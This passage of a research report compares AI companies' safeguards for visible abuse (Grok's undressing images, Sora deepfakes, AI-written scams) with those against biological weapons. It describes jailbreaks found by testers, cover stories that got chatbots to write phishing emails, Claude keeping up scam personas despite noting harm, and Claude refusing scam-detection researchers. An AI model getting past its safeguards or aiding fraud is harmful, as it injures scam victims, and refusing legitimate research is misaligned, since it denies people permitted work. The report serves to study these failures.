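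The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks in their services. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), one question is whether X submitted a risk assessment before it added Grok's functions. That case also appears undecided. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

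The EU has moved faster with a new law than with the old one. On 2 December, its AI Act began to prohibit AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with heavy fines for violations. The ban exempts systems with adequate technical safeguards, according to Kitson (2026) in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, so a general-purpose tool like Grok can stay on the market if its filters are good enough. The Commission is still consulting on how the ban should work in practice and is accepting comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

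*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the biggest "nudifier" sites, which undress people in photographs, were still online on the ban's first day and that nobody could verify their safeguards. Fontana and colleagues cite research by Cuevas and Ribeiro, who found that a new American law did not reduce activity on three forums where people make such images. Those sites and forums have little business beyond the abuse, but X could lose advertisers and its listing in the app stores, so the same law could have more effect on it.

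### Why the safeguard was missing

xAI can't plausibly say that the problem surprised it. The fullest account of the year before the scandal is a Washington Post investigation from February 2026 by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. They relied on internal documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, among others, some of them anonymous. Musk and xAI did not respond to their questions.

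When Musk left his government post in May 2025, Grok was dozens of places behind ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps. He became a constant presence at xAI's offices and used meeting after meeting to promote "user active seconds", a new measure of how long people spend talking to Grok. Holmström and Milgrom's model of a worker with two tasks predicts that staff will put their effort into what the boss measures. Within weeks xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime companion instructed to be jealous and possessive of the user.

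xAI also loosened its rules on sexual content. It had originally told several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so as not to teach the chatbot to make it. By summer 2025 that rule had changed. One person who worked with the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone from the spring onwards, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. The December launch therefore gave a huge audience to a weakness that at least one worker had been watching for months.

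Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The teams also had trouble finding out whom to tell at xAI. X's existing defences suited the problem poorly because platforms usually find child sexual abuse material by matching pictures against a database of known illegal images, which doesn't include newly generated ones. In early December, three senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving.

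The scandal seems to have helped business at first. Average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than on the same days in December, according to Sensor Tower, a market research firm. Grok entered Apple's top ten, and Musk boasted about its rankings. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that the site had just reached the highest engagement in its history, but he didn't mention the images. This doesn't prove that undressing brought in the users. Musk was promoting a new Grok model in the same weeks, and some people may have downloaded the app because it was in the news.

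Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". That doesn't contradict the CCDH's count, which included children in bikinis. He added that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that when "adversarial hacking" of its prompts produces something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately". That account is hard to reconcile with early January, when users got bikini images simply by asking for them.

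Profit probably isn't the whole explanation. Most of the biggest AI companies also want users, yet they kept strict limits on editing pictures of real people. xAI was behind them and had more to gain from attention. Musk had also marketed Grok from the start as edgier than its "woke" competitors, and he may have disliked the restrictions for their own sake. Still, a company that measures success in seconds of use has a reason to leave a popular form of abuse alone until someone makes it expensive. That had happened by June. Clubic reports that SpaceX, the Musk company that now owns xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing. That is roughly half the cost of the $1 billion scandal in the earlier worked example.

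### What xAI did about weapons

xAI's August 2025 model card covers Grok 4, the model it was then selling. On one test of practical virology, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71%, depending on the version, while human experts scored 22%. xAI wrote that it put bioweapons first because they could do the most harm, and that it had therefore added narrow filters "across all product surfaces" to block detailed help with the critical steps of making one. It added similar filters for chemical weapons. For hacking it judged that Grok's ordinary refusals were enough, because the model was still weaker than a human professional.

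The same document mentions a filter against requests for child sexual abuse material on the business version and the consumer web version of Grok 4. It reports no tests of image generation.

xAI built its biological filters first, without a scandal forcing it to, which counts against the spending version of the critics' claim. The order does fit the idea that lost revenue decides which safeguards a company builds, because refusing to help with a pathogen barely reduced "user active seconds".

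But an early filter can be cheap. For most of 2025, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, xAI's AI safety team consisted of two or three people, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. Vergnolle cites this figure as a reason for the image scandal. The team's job, though, was to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons, so its size is better evidence that xAI neglected catastrophic misuse. A team that small can install a filter, but it can hardly keep attacking the filter to see whether it holds while also watching for suspicious accounts and testing each new model. Federal investigators later got Grok and three of its competitors to help them plan an attack on the power grid. xAI seems to have underspent in 2025 on preventing both kinds of misuse, which supports the shortfall version and leaves little support for the spending version.

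xAI has since claimed a large improvement. In September 2026 the company LatchBio tested how well AI models spot biological hazards disguised as ordinary research, using 46 such tasks alongside routine ones. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and that no other model tested passed 50% on both. The result is good compared with Grok's competitors, but it also means that the model failed to refuse about two in five of the hazardous tasks. How Grok does in other tests is a separate matter.

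xAI also writes that it considers wrongly refusing legitimate biologists a risk "equally serious" to helping malicious users. Refusals do have a cost, since a model that won't analyse a virus sample could delay the detection of an outbreak. As a general rule, though, it is hard to defend. A biologist whom Grok wrongly refuses can usually get the work done another way, and the worst that a malicious user could do is far larger than the worst that most refusals could cause.

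### What would carry over to a catastrophe

X's January fixes were highly specific to the undressing of real people. A rule against putting real people in revealing clothes does not restrict help with making a pathogen. Limiting access to paying users might help a little, since payments leave a trail for the police, but someone planning a mass killing can afford a subscription. Blocking by country suits images that are legal in some places and not in others, but it would be useless for weapons instructions, which a person could get in one country and use in another.

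X took ten days to impose its first limit and sixteen to impose its second. That would be too slow for a gap in the biological filters, because a malicious user could easily copy down the answers within ten days.

Some of what the scandal revealed applies to other kinds of misuse. Fontana and colleagues found that abusers often worked in small steps, changing a person's clothes, pose or surroundings a little at a time, and they recommend safeguards that look at the whole conversation. Such safeguards might also catch someone who splits a weapons question into innocent-looking pieces, which is much the same trick. Matching against known images misses new ones, just as a filter that only recognises known pathogens would miss a new pathogen. X's safety staff would have needed to know whom to call at xAI in any emergency.

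There is little evidence that xAI has applied these lessons to weapons. Its September 2026 account describes monitoring for patterns of misuse across whole sessions and users, which is the right kind of defence, but does not connect it with the image scandal. Hiring is a more likely link between the scandal and weapons safeguards. Siddiqui and colleagues report that after the scandal xAI tried to recruit more people to its AI safety team and advertised for a manager to deal with law enforcement. Another advertised job involved building models to detect violations "in areas like abuse, spam, and child safety". The scandal will have strengthened the defences against catastrophe if the new staff also work on weapons, but if they spend their time on whatever is in the news, the team will have grown without getting much better at its job of preventing major harms.

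## Two OpenAI launches in 2025: ChatGPT agent and Sora 2

xAI is an unusual company, and its record may partly reflect Musk's tastes. OpenAI offers a cleaner comparison, because in 2025 it released two very different products 75 days apart under the same chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 July it launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web, runs code and uses a person's online accounts to carry out long tasks. It had extensive protections against biological weapons from the first day. On 30 September OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator, along with an app for sharing the results. It spent the next three weeks changing Sora's rules after complaints from film studios, an actor and the family of Martin Luther King Jr.

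### A precaution without proof

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written policy on severe risks, requires extra safeguards once a model reaches "High" capability in biology, meaning it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the product's safety report, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. It applied the High safeguards anyway, for the first time in biology, as Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* notes. OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over it.

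The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave the agent ten very hard questions whose answers are in obscure publications. The agent got four right, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the agent did no better than older models. OpenAI also gave seven experts a version that would not refuse requests. The experts thought it could do days of research in minutes, but also that its mistakes could lead someone with some experience to waste months of work.

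Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who could not say for sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause harm, but believed that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

A user who wanted help with a weapon had to get past several layers of safeguards. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse such requests and to give only general answers about research that could be used for either medicine or weapons. A fast classifier checked all of the agent's traffic for biological content and passed any it found to a slower reasoning model, which determined whether the user could see the answer. OpenAI also looked for suspicious accounts to ban and invited selected researchers to search for universal jailbreaks after launch.

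OpenAI set these filters to block too much rather than too little. On examples chosen to be difficult, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. Neither rate applies to everyday use, where dangerous requests are much rarer.

### What the testers found

The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds of attack and repair. The institute began with o3 and an older set of safeguards, but all seven jailbreaks also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI had given the institute help that a criminal would not have, including the text of its policy and the private reasoning of its monitors. OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven and would share the updated system for further testing, but at launch the public had no independent confirmation that the patches worked.

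FAR.AI, a research group, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial weaknesses, each of which got past some of the safeguard layers but not all. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, which could become a single point of failure. It still judged the agent harder to jailbreak on biology than other models it had tested comparably.

OpenAI also recruited 16 testers with PhDs relevant to biosafety. They submitted 179 sets of conversations, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal limits for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content, but it did not publish how many cases it resolved each way.

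A trial with novices provided the weakest reassurance. OpenAI quizzed people without a biology background on making anthrax or abrin, a plant poison, with and without the agent. With it, the average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on abrin and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on anthrax. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest one. The quizzes also lasted only an hour, while OpenAI expected a real attacker to need the model for weeks or months.

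*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and for the amount of outside testing. A more sceptical review, *ChatGPT Agent*, objected that OpenAI had not said whether it met its own High standard for security controls, and that outsiders could hardly check such a claim. OpenAI kept the precaution after the launch, treating the reasoning version of GPT-5, its next flagship model, as High in biology on the same grounds.

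### Three complaints about Sora

Sora 2 also launched with safeguards. A user could record their own face and voice as a "cameo" and decide who could put them in videos. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company blocked videos of real people who had not consented in this way, did not support generating videos of public figures from text prompts, and restricted uploads of realistic photographs of people. Downloaded videos carried a moving watermark, and new users needed an invitation. OpenAI's usage policy already banned using another person's likeness without permission, and the *Sora System Card* for the first version had named misuse of likeness as a risk. As described, these protections were much stronger than those X gave people three months later, when it let Grok edit their photographs.

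The Sora app passed a million downloads in under five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), and complaints about it began almost as quickly.

The first concerned copyrighted characters. OpenAI had allowed these by default, and users made videos including one of SpongeBob SquarePants cooking illegal drugs. Cartoon Brew reported that talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out, and that legal experts predicted lawsuits. In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised owners more control, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness". Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners’ control for Sora AI video app* (2025) dates that post to 3 October, three days after launch. On 20 October, Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025) still described the block as a future step, reporting that OpenAI "will block" well-known characters from its public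 feed.

The second complaint was about videos of dead people. Users had Sora show Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and acting out racial stereotypes. On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company was blocking videos of him. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) reports that OpenAI still saw "strong free speech interests" in letting people depict historical figures, but accepted that estates should have the final say. Other estates could ask for the same block, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*, but this left families to find out about the videos and object.

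The actor Bryan Cranston made the third complaint, telling his union, SAG-AFTRA, that Sora was reproducing his face and voice without his consent. In a joint statement with Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies on 20 October, OpenAI expressed regret for "these unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its filters (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

OpenAI made a different mistake in each case. It chose a permissive rule for characters. It seems to have exempted dead public figures from its consent rule, which it then defended on free speech grounds. It had the right rule for Cranston from the start, but its filters did not enforce it.

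AP (2026) wrote that OpenAI cracked down on videos of public figures "only after an outcry". But the company also faced legal risk. It made its quickest promise to the studios, which own valuable copyrights and can afford to sue. King's estate and Cranston's union could also bring legal challenges, and in California heirs control a public figure's likeness for 70 years after death. The critics may therefore give too much weight to bad publicity and too little to the victim's ability to take legal action.

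OpenAI later loosened one of its original limits. SecurityBrief UK reports that users could make videos from photographs of family and friends if they attested that those people had consented. OpenAI moderated these videos more strictly than cameos, but the consent check was no stronger than the tick box that Consumer Reports found in voice-cloning products.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora. It had published a new overview of the product's safeguards one day earlier, according to the date in Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website shut on 26 April, and the version that other companies could build on was due to end on 24 September.

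Deepfakes were probably not the main reason OpenAI closed Sora. According to Kotaku, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sora peaked at about a million daily users and then fell below 500,000. A person familiar with the matter told the Journal that it was losing roughly $1 million a day. Forbes had estimated the cost of making the videos at $15 million a day, according to Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026). Neither dollar figure comes from OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* lists copyright trouble and staff worries about the brand among the product's problems. But Tangermann, also drawing on the Journal, writes that OpenAI closed Sora to free computing power for its coding and business products, not because of its cost or the legal risk.

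Sora may come back as a tool for professional film-makers. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, describes talks in October about handing it to a start-up that would develop the tool, but the two sides had not agreed terms. Studios that license such a tool would have their own reasons to respect copyright, but the safeguards for everyone else would depend on a new company with far less money than OpenAI.

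### The two launches side by side

| | ChatGPT agent: biological weapons | Sora 2: likenesses and characters |
|---|---|---|
| When the safeguard came | Before release | Consent controls before release. OpenAI promised control over characters after 3 days, blocked King after 16 and announced stronger likeness filters after 20. |
| What prompted it | OpenAI's policy on severe risks, and its decision to apply the policy without proof | For the later changes, complaints from studios, King's estate, and Cranston and his union |
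| Cost in use or growth | Some harmless biology requests blocked; no published rate for everyday use | Some popular videos lost; no published estimate of users lost |
| Who checked it | British and American government testers, FAR.AI and 16 specialists | Outside testers from OpenAI's own network before launch, then the people who appeared in the videos |

The two launches count against the spending version of the critics' claim. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI described more than a year of work on biological and chemical risks and had several outside organisations try to break the resulting safeguards. For Sora 2, it named no outside organisation that had tested the safeguards. The launches fit the incentive version better, because OpenAI changed Sora's rules soon after the complaints, and the Preparedness Framework, rather than publicity, could explain why the agent was protected early.

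OpenAI did guard against some visible abuse in Sora. In its own tests, the safeguards stopped 98.4% of sexual videos that used someone's likeness, and at least 95% of unsafe videos in every other category it reported, including violence and extremism. None of those categories covered otherwise harmless videos that used a person's likeness without consent, and the October complaints were largely about such videos. Holmström and Milgrom's model would lead us to expect this gap, because a team that has to raise its scores on nudity and violence will focus on those categories.

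A reasoning model trained on OpenAI's content rules reviewed Sora's finished videos, much as one reviewed the agent's biology answers. It is easy to reuse this kind of monitor for both everyday and catastrophic misuse, but harder to reuse the rules it enforces. A monitor that enforced OpenAI's rules perfectly would still have let the King videos through if those rules allowed them.

### Policy, definitions and the need for users

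The difference between the launches may have little to do with fear of bad press. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the company to act on biological risks before a release, and it had no similar commitment for likenesses. Its usage policy did forbid the unauthorised use of a likeness, but that rule applied to customers. An internal advisory group had to decide whether the agent's safeguards were good enough, and the Sora 2 card describes no such review for likenesses.

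The policy explains much of how the agent got its safeguards. It does not fully explain why OpenAI used them, because the company lacked definitive evidence that the agent had crossed the threshold and could have argued that it hadn't. It also does not explain why OpenAI wrote such a policy for biology and not for deepfakes. Two plausible reasons are fear of a catastrophe and the credit that groups such as NTI give for caution.

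Biology and likenesses both have plenty of grey areas, though abuse of a likeness may be harder to define than help with a weapon. A fake video of a president can be satire, history or fraud, depending on who watches it and what they know. In biology, the same laboratory method can help make a vaccine or a weapon. OpenAI acknowledged that experts disagree about where to draw the line, and it dealt with the uncertainty by blocking too much. It could have done the same in Sora by refusing all famous characters and all dead celebrities until it had better rules. Cranston's case was easy to define, since he was alive and had not consented, but it was hard to detect because a filter has to recognise a vast number of faces and voices.

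OpenAI's need for users best explains its rule on characters. OpenAI released the app to win some of the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that go to TikTok and Instagram, AP reports. Willison (2025) guessed at launch that cameos were an attempt to repeat the success of ChatGPT's image generator, which had signed up 100 million people in its first week. In the post that promised control over characters, Altman also wrote that OpenAI would "have to somehow make money for video generation" and planned to share revenue with the characters' owners. Disney later agreed to license characters including Mickey Mouse for Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, but the deal ended when Sora did, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Famous characters were worth far more to a young video app than detailed help with pathogens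 was to ChatGPT agent. The invitation system counts somewhat against this explanation, because a company that cared only about growth would have opened the app to everyone.

A company with no bias toward visible abuse might also have treated the two products differently, because some mistakes are easier to correct than others. Altman wrote that OpenAI would make "some missteps" with Sora and try to fix them very quickly. That approach is reasonable for cartoon characters but less so for real people. OpenAI could have asked the families of dead people before allowing videos of them. By the time it blocked new videos of King, copies of earlier ones had spread to other social networks, where OpenAI could not delete them. Zelda Williams begged strangers to stop sending her videos of her dead father, the actor Robin Williams.

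## Scams, a frequent harm that seldom embarrasses one company

In January 2026, Grok's own account posted pictures on X of people it had digitally undressed, so anyone who saw one could tell which chatbot had made it. Sora's videos carried a watermark. Nothing in a phishing email shows which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it. Bengio and colleagues note that it is hard to trace AI-generated content even to the person who made it.

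Scams therefore help to separate how common a harm is from whether the public blames a named AI company for it, which the critics' claim treats as the same thing. Scams are very common, but few victims could name an AI company to blame. Companies' defences against scams should be among their strongest if they guard best against the most common harms, but could be weak if they guard best against blame.

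### Six chatbots and 108 volunteers

In September 2025, Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* described a test in which reporters asked six chatbots for phishing emails aimed at older people. Grok wrote one for a fake charity and, without being asked, suggested a more urgent "click now" ending. ChatGPT, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek mostly refused when the reporters made the fraud obvious, but all five complied after mild persuasion or a simple cover story, such as needing the emails for a novel or for research on phishing. GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, refused at first but wrote three fundraising emails for a fictional charity after the tester added "Please help".

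The refusals were also inconsistent. Grok declined to write an email asking pensioners for their life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later in a new chat. ChatGPT and Meta AI did the same for a user who claimed to be a novelist, while Claude and Gemini consistently refused. DeepSeek proposed sending victims to a real charity's website afterwards, so that they would take longer to realise they had been scammed.

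The reporters picked the nine most convincing emails from several dozen. Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who studies phishing, then sent them to 108 older volunteers in California who had agreed to join a study about emails. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 12 of the 108 (11%) clicked on a link. With so few people, the true rate for this group could be from about 6% to 18%. Using the most convincing emails probably raised the rate, but the volunteers knew they were in a study, which may have lowered it.

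Reuters also cited the cybersecurity company Proofpoint, which found that 5.8% of the test scam emails its clients sent to their own staff had worked. The comparable figure for Heiding and Lermen's trial is 4.5%, the share of their 268 emails that drew a click. The 11% rate is higher because it counts volunteers, most of whom received more than one email. The trial therefore gives no reason to think that older people are unusually easy to fool. It also doesn't show that AI writes better scams than people do, because it included no emails written by people. An earlier study of university students, led by Heiding, found that ChatGPT's phishing emails could work as well as human ones. The main advantage for a criminal is that AI can write endless variations for almost nothing.

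Heiding and Lermen also tested six models with 40 prompts each. In some prompts they asked openly for a phishing email, and in others they claimed academic authority or said that the safety filters were off. Some prompts didn't mention fraud, such as a request for a message from a grandchild in distress asking a grandparent to send money quickly. Claude and GPT-5 complied least often. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with at least one kind of prompt. Scams like the grandchild message are hard to filter because a real grandchild who had lost a wallet abroad might want the same message.

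The industry has known about this problem since at least March 2023, when OpenAI wrote in its report on GPT-4 that the model was useful for drafting phishing emails and that it had trained its models to refuse malicious requests of this kind. Two and a half years later, GPT-5 refused such a request but complied after one polite follow-up.

The prospect of bad press evidently influences some companies more than others. Of the six companies, only Google told Reuters that it had changed anything. After a reporter told it that Gemini had written a phishing email and recommended the best hours for sending it, Google said it had retrained the chatbot, but it declined to give details. Google acted before the story came out, when a journalist could already link Gemini to a scam. OpenAI declined to comment, and xAI and DeepSeek did not respond.

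### Newer tests

A more recent test, *I Do Intend to Deliver* (November 2026), used a whole conversation instead of a single email. Ten current models played the seller in an advance-fee scam, in which the victim pays up front for something that never arrives. Eight ran the conversation when asked, sometimes even when they identified it as a scam.

The leading closed models, whose weights are not public, did best, usually without refusing. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and GPT often stayed in the conversation but backed down or sold honestly, which a test that counted only refusals would have missed. The results may slightly overstate how safe the safer models are, because those models also suspected a test most often. In nine conversations, Opus noted in its reasoning that the payment address ended in "example.com".

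Strict refusals can also hinder people who fight scams. For *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026), researchers needed example text-message scams to help develop ways of detecting them. They explained this to Claude, but it would not play the scammer convincingly, so they switched to Qwen, a Chinese model they could run on their own computers, and produced 3,201 conversations. A criminal could switch just as easily, which limits how much good any one company's refusals can do.

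### What Meta's documents show about incentives

The most detailed evidence of how a company weighs scams against revenue comes from Meta's advertising business. It shows the incentives of an advertising platform but doesn't show how well Meta AI or any other model resists misuse.

*Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, published by the Pulitzer Prizes, reproduces stories based on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The first, by Horwitz, is from November 2025 and includes replies from Meta spokesman Andy Stone.

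| What the documents show | Stone's reply |
|---|---|
| Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion. | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate ads. The true figure was lower, but he would not give it. |
| In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. |
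| Meta's leaders decided to do more vetting of advertisers only in response to impending regulation. | This is not Meta's policy. |

The documents leave some doubt about how strict the 0.15% limit was. Meta also planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025. It could have done that under a strict limit only if honest advertisers had bought most of the ad space scammers gave up. But the manager in charge told staff "We have specific revenue guardrails", which sounds more like a limit than a forecast.

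Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads, but it was earning $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads with the highest legal risk, such as those that falsely claimed to represent a brand or public figure. According to one document, that revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. Meta was therefore much like the company in the earlier example that would lose more profit by stopping an abuse than it would save by avoiding a scandal.

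The documents also show which victims Meta helped first. In 2022 it classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers. Ordinary users got much less attention. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users sent about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. A plan from October 2024 gave priority to countries where Meta feared regulators would soon act. This strongly supports the incentive version of the critics' claim, because within one type of harm Meta gave priority to the cases in which somebody powerful might complain.

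Meta also gave up an effective defence against scams. A second story, by Horwitz and Tham, reports that a special team cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue in the second half of 2024. Meta disbanded the team after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, became involved, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

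AI companies have less to lose than Meta by turning scammers away. Meta sells scammers access to an audience, a business worth billions of dollars a year. *I Do Intend to Deliver* calls the cost of using an AI model in a scam negligible beside a fee of $35 or $70. Losing honest customers matters more to an AI company. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that having the least restrictive policies is "an advantage for getting traffic". Dave Willner, who once led OpenAI's trust and safety team, said that companies balance refusing too much against refusing too little to stay competitive.

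### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Both companies say they investigate scam networks and ban their accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes its latest case, a network probably based in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. The network used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to its targets, invent lovers and investment experts, and forge passports and legal notices. Some users kept records of workers' debts and fines, which suggested forced labour. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

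OpenAI estimated from the scammers' messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but it doesn't know how much the victims lost. WhatsApp provided the lead, so the case doesn't show whether OpenAI's own monitoring would have found the network. Earlier cases were similar. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covered networks that probably began in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and Sophia (2026) describes a fake dating service that, by OpenAI's estimate, defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month.

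Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT there. One, Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan held on the border between Myanmar and Thailand until April 2025, said it was the AI tool that scammers used most.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a larger scam. An app studio in China built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with invented people run by Claude, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks in April, more than 4,700 of these personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or roughly 90 per person. Users paid to keep talking. The studio also hired real people to make video calls to convince suspicious users that the apps were genuine.

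Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In a few cases, including some where users disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but carried on. Claude had refused the researchers who explained their purpose, but the studio hid its own. Anthropic had to look across many accounts to find the fraud, so better refusals would not have solved this problem. It banned the accounts and shared its findings with Apple, Google and other AI companies.

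These reports are useful for understanding how scammers work, but they are a poor guide to how well the companies stop them. Neither company publishes what it spends on fighting scams or estimates how many networks it misses, and no independent body has checked the results. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. But that total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, so it doesn't measure action against fraud.

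The cases in Anthropic's September report are also a poor guide to the company's priorities. The report includes one case of a scam network and five of biological research, but Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. Romance scams were no longer novel, since Anthropic (2025) had already described a bot that helped run them.

### Do scams fit the claim?

Scams are evidence against the idea that companies guard best against everyday abuse in general. Few harms are more frequent, yet in 2025 a novice could get past the refusals of every major chatbot that Reuters tried. Scams fit better with the idea that incentives steer safeguards toward visible abuse, if "visible" means recognizable as one company's fault. The evidence for this from AI companies is thin, mainly weak refusals and a single fix by Google. Meta's documents show the pattern much more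 clearly, but they concern a different business.

A company that wanted only to reduce harm might also accept weak refusals, because scam emails look like ordinary emails and criminals can easily get them elsewhere. It would do better to look for networks of suspicious accounts, as OpenAI and Anthropic say they do. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has made this choice or neglected the problem.

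The account investigations are also the part of this work most likely to help against catastrophic misuse. The dating-app studio and some of the scientists in the same report's biology cases reached Claude through resellers that rotate accounts to get around Anthropic's country limits. A system that finds and shuts down resellers would help against both groups.

Heiding and Lermen suggest making AI companies legally responsible for losses caused by inadequate safeguards, and requiring them to monitor for misuse. Current laws mostly punish the scammer. Texas, for example, has made it a crime to use AI-generated media in financial scams, but does not hold the AI company liable. To win damages from an AI company, a victim would have to show which company's model wrote the scam email. A regulator could enforce a duty to monitor without tracing any particular scam.

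## Anthropic's filters against biological weapons

In 2025 a novice could get any major chatbot to write a scam email, although scams hurt people every day. By contrast, no known attack has used a biological weapon that AI helped to make, yet since May 2025 Anthropic has run a second AI system to screen conversations with its strongest models for help with making one. An early research version of this filter added almost a quarter to the cost of running the model. A company that cared only about embarrassment would seem to have little reason to spend that much on a threat with no known precedent. The filters are therefore the strongest apparent counterexample to the critics' claim.

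### A precaution in May 2025

Anthropic's policy on severe risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, groups protections into AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025 every Claude model ran under level 2 (ASL-2), which included training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use such weapons.

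Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without establishing that the model could do this. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 had done clearly better than an earlier model on some weapons-related tests, so the company could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy requires the stronger protections unless the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. OpenAI reasoned similarly about ChatGPT agent two months later. Anthropic also wanted practice with the protections before it needed them, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was safe without them.

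Some of the protections made the model harder to misuse. Besides the filters, Anthropic reviewed conversations afterwards, paid people who reported universal jailbreaks, and planned to repair weaknesses within days or weeks. Vetted organisations could get exemptions for legitimate research. Other protections guarded the model's weights against theft, using more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit, which gives the company a chance to notice.

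ASL-3's filters at first covered only biological weapons, and its security controls were aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state groups. Anthropic wrote that the new measures were not meant to stop misuse unrelated to CBRN weapons, jailbreaks that work on only some questions, or requests for single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin, a nerve agent. It focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many difficult steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them. Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, alongside Opus 4 under the weaker ASL-2.

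### From written rules to a working filter

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers. Its researchers Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how to build them:

1. People write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the filter should allow and what it should block. The list for chemical weapons allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with producing restricted chemicals on a large scale.
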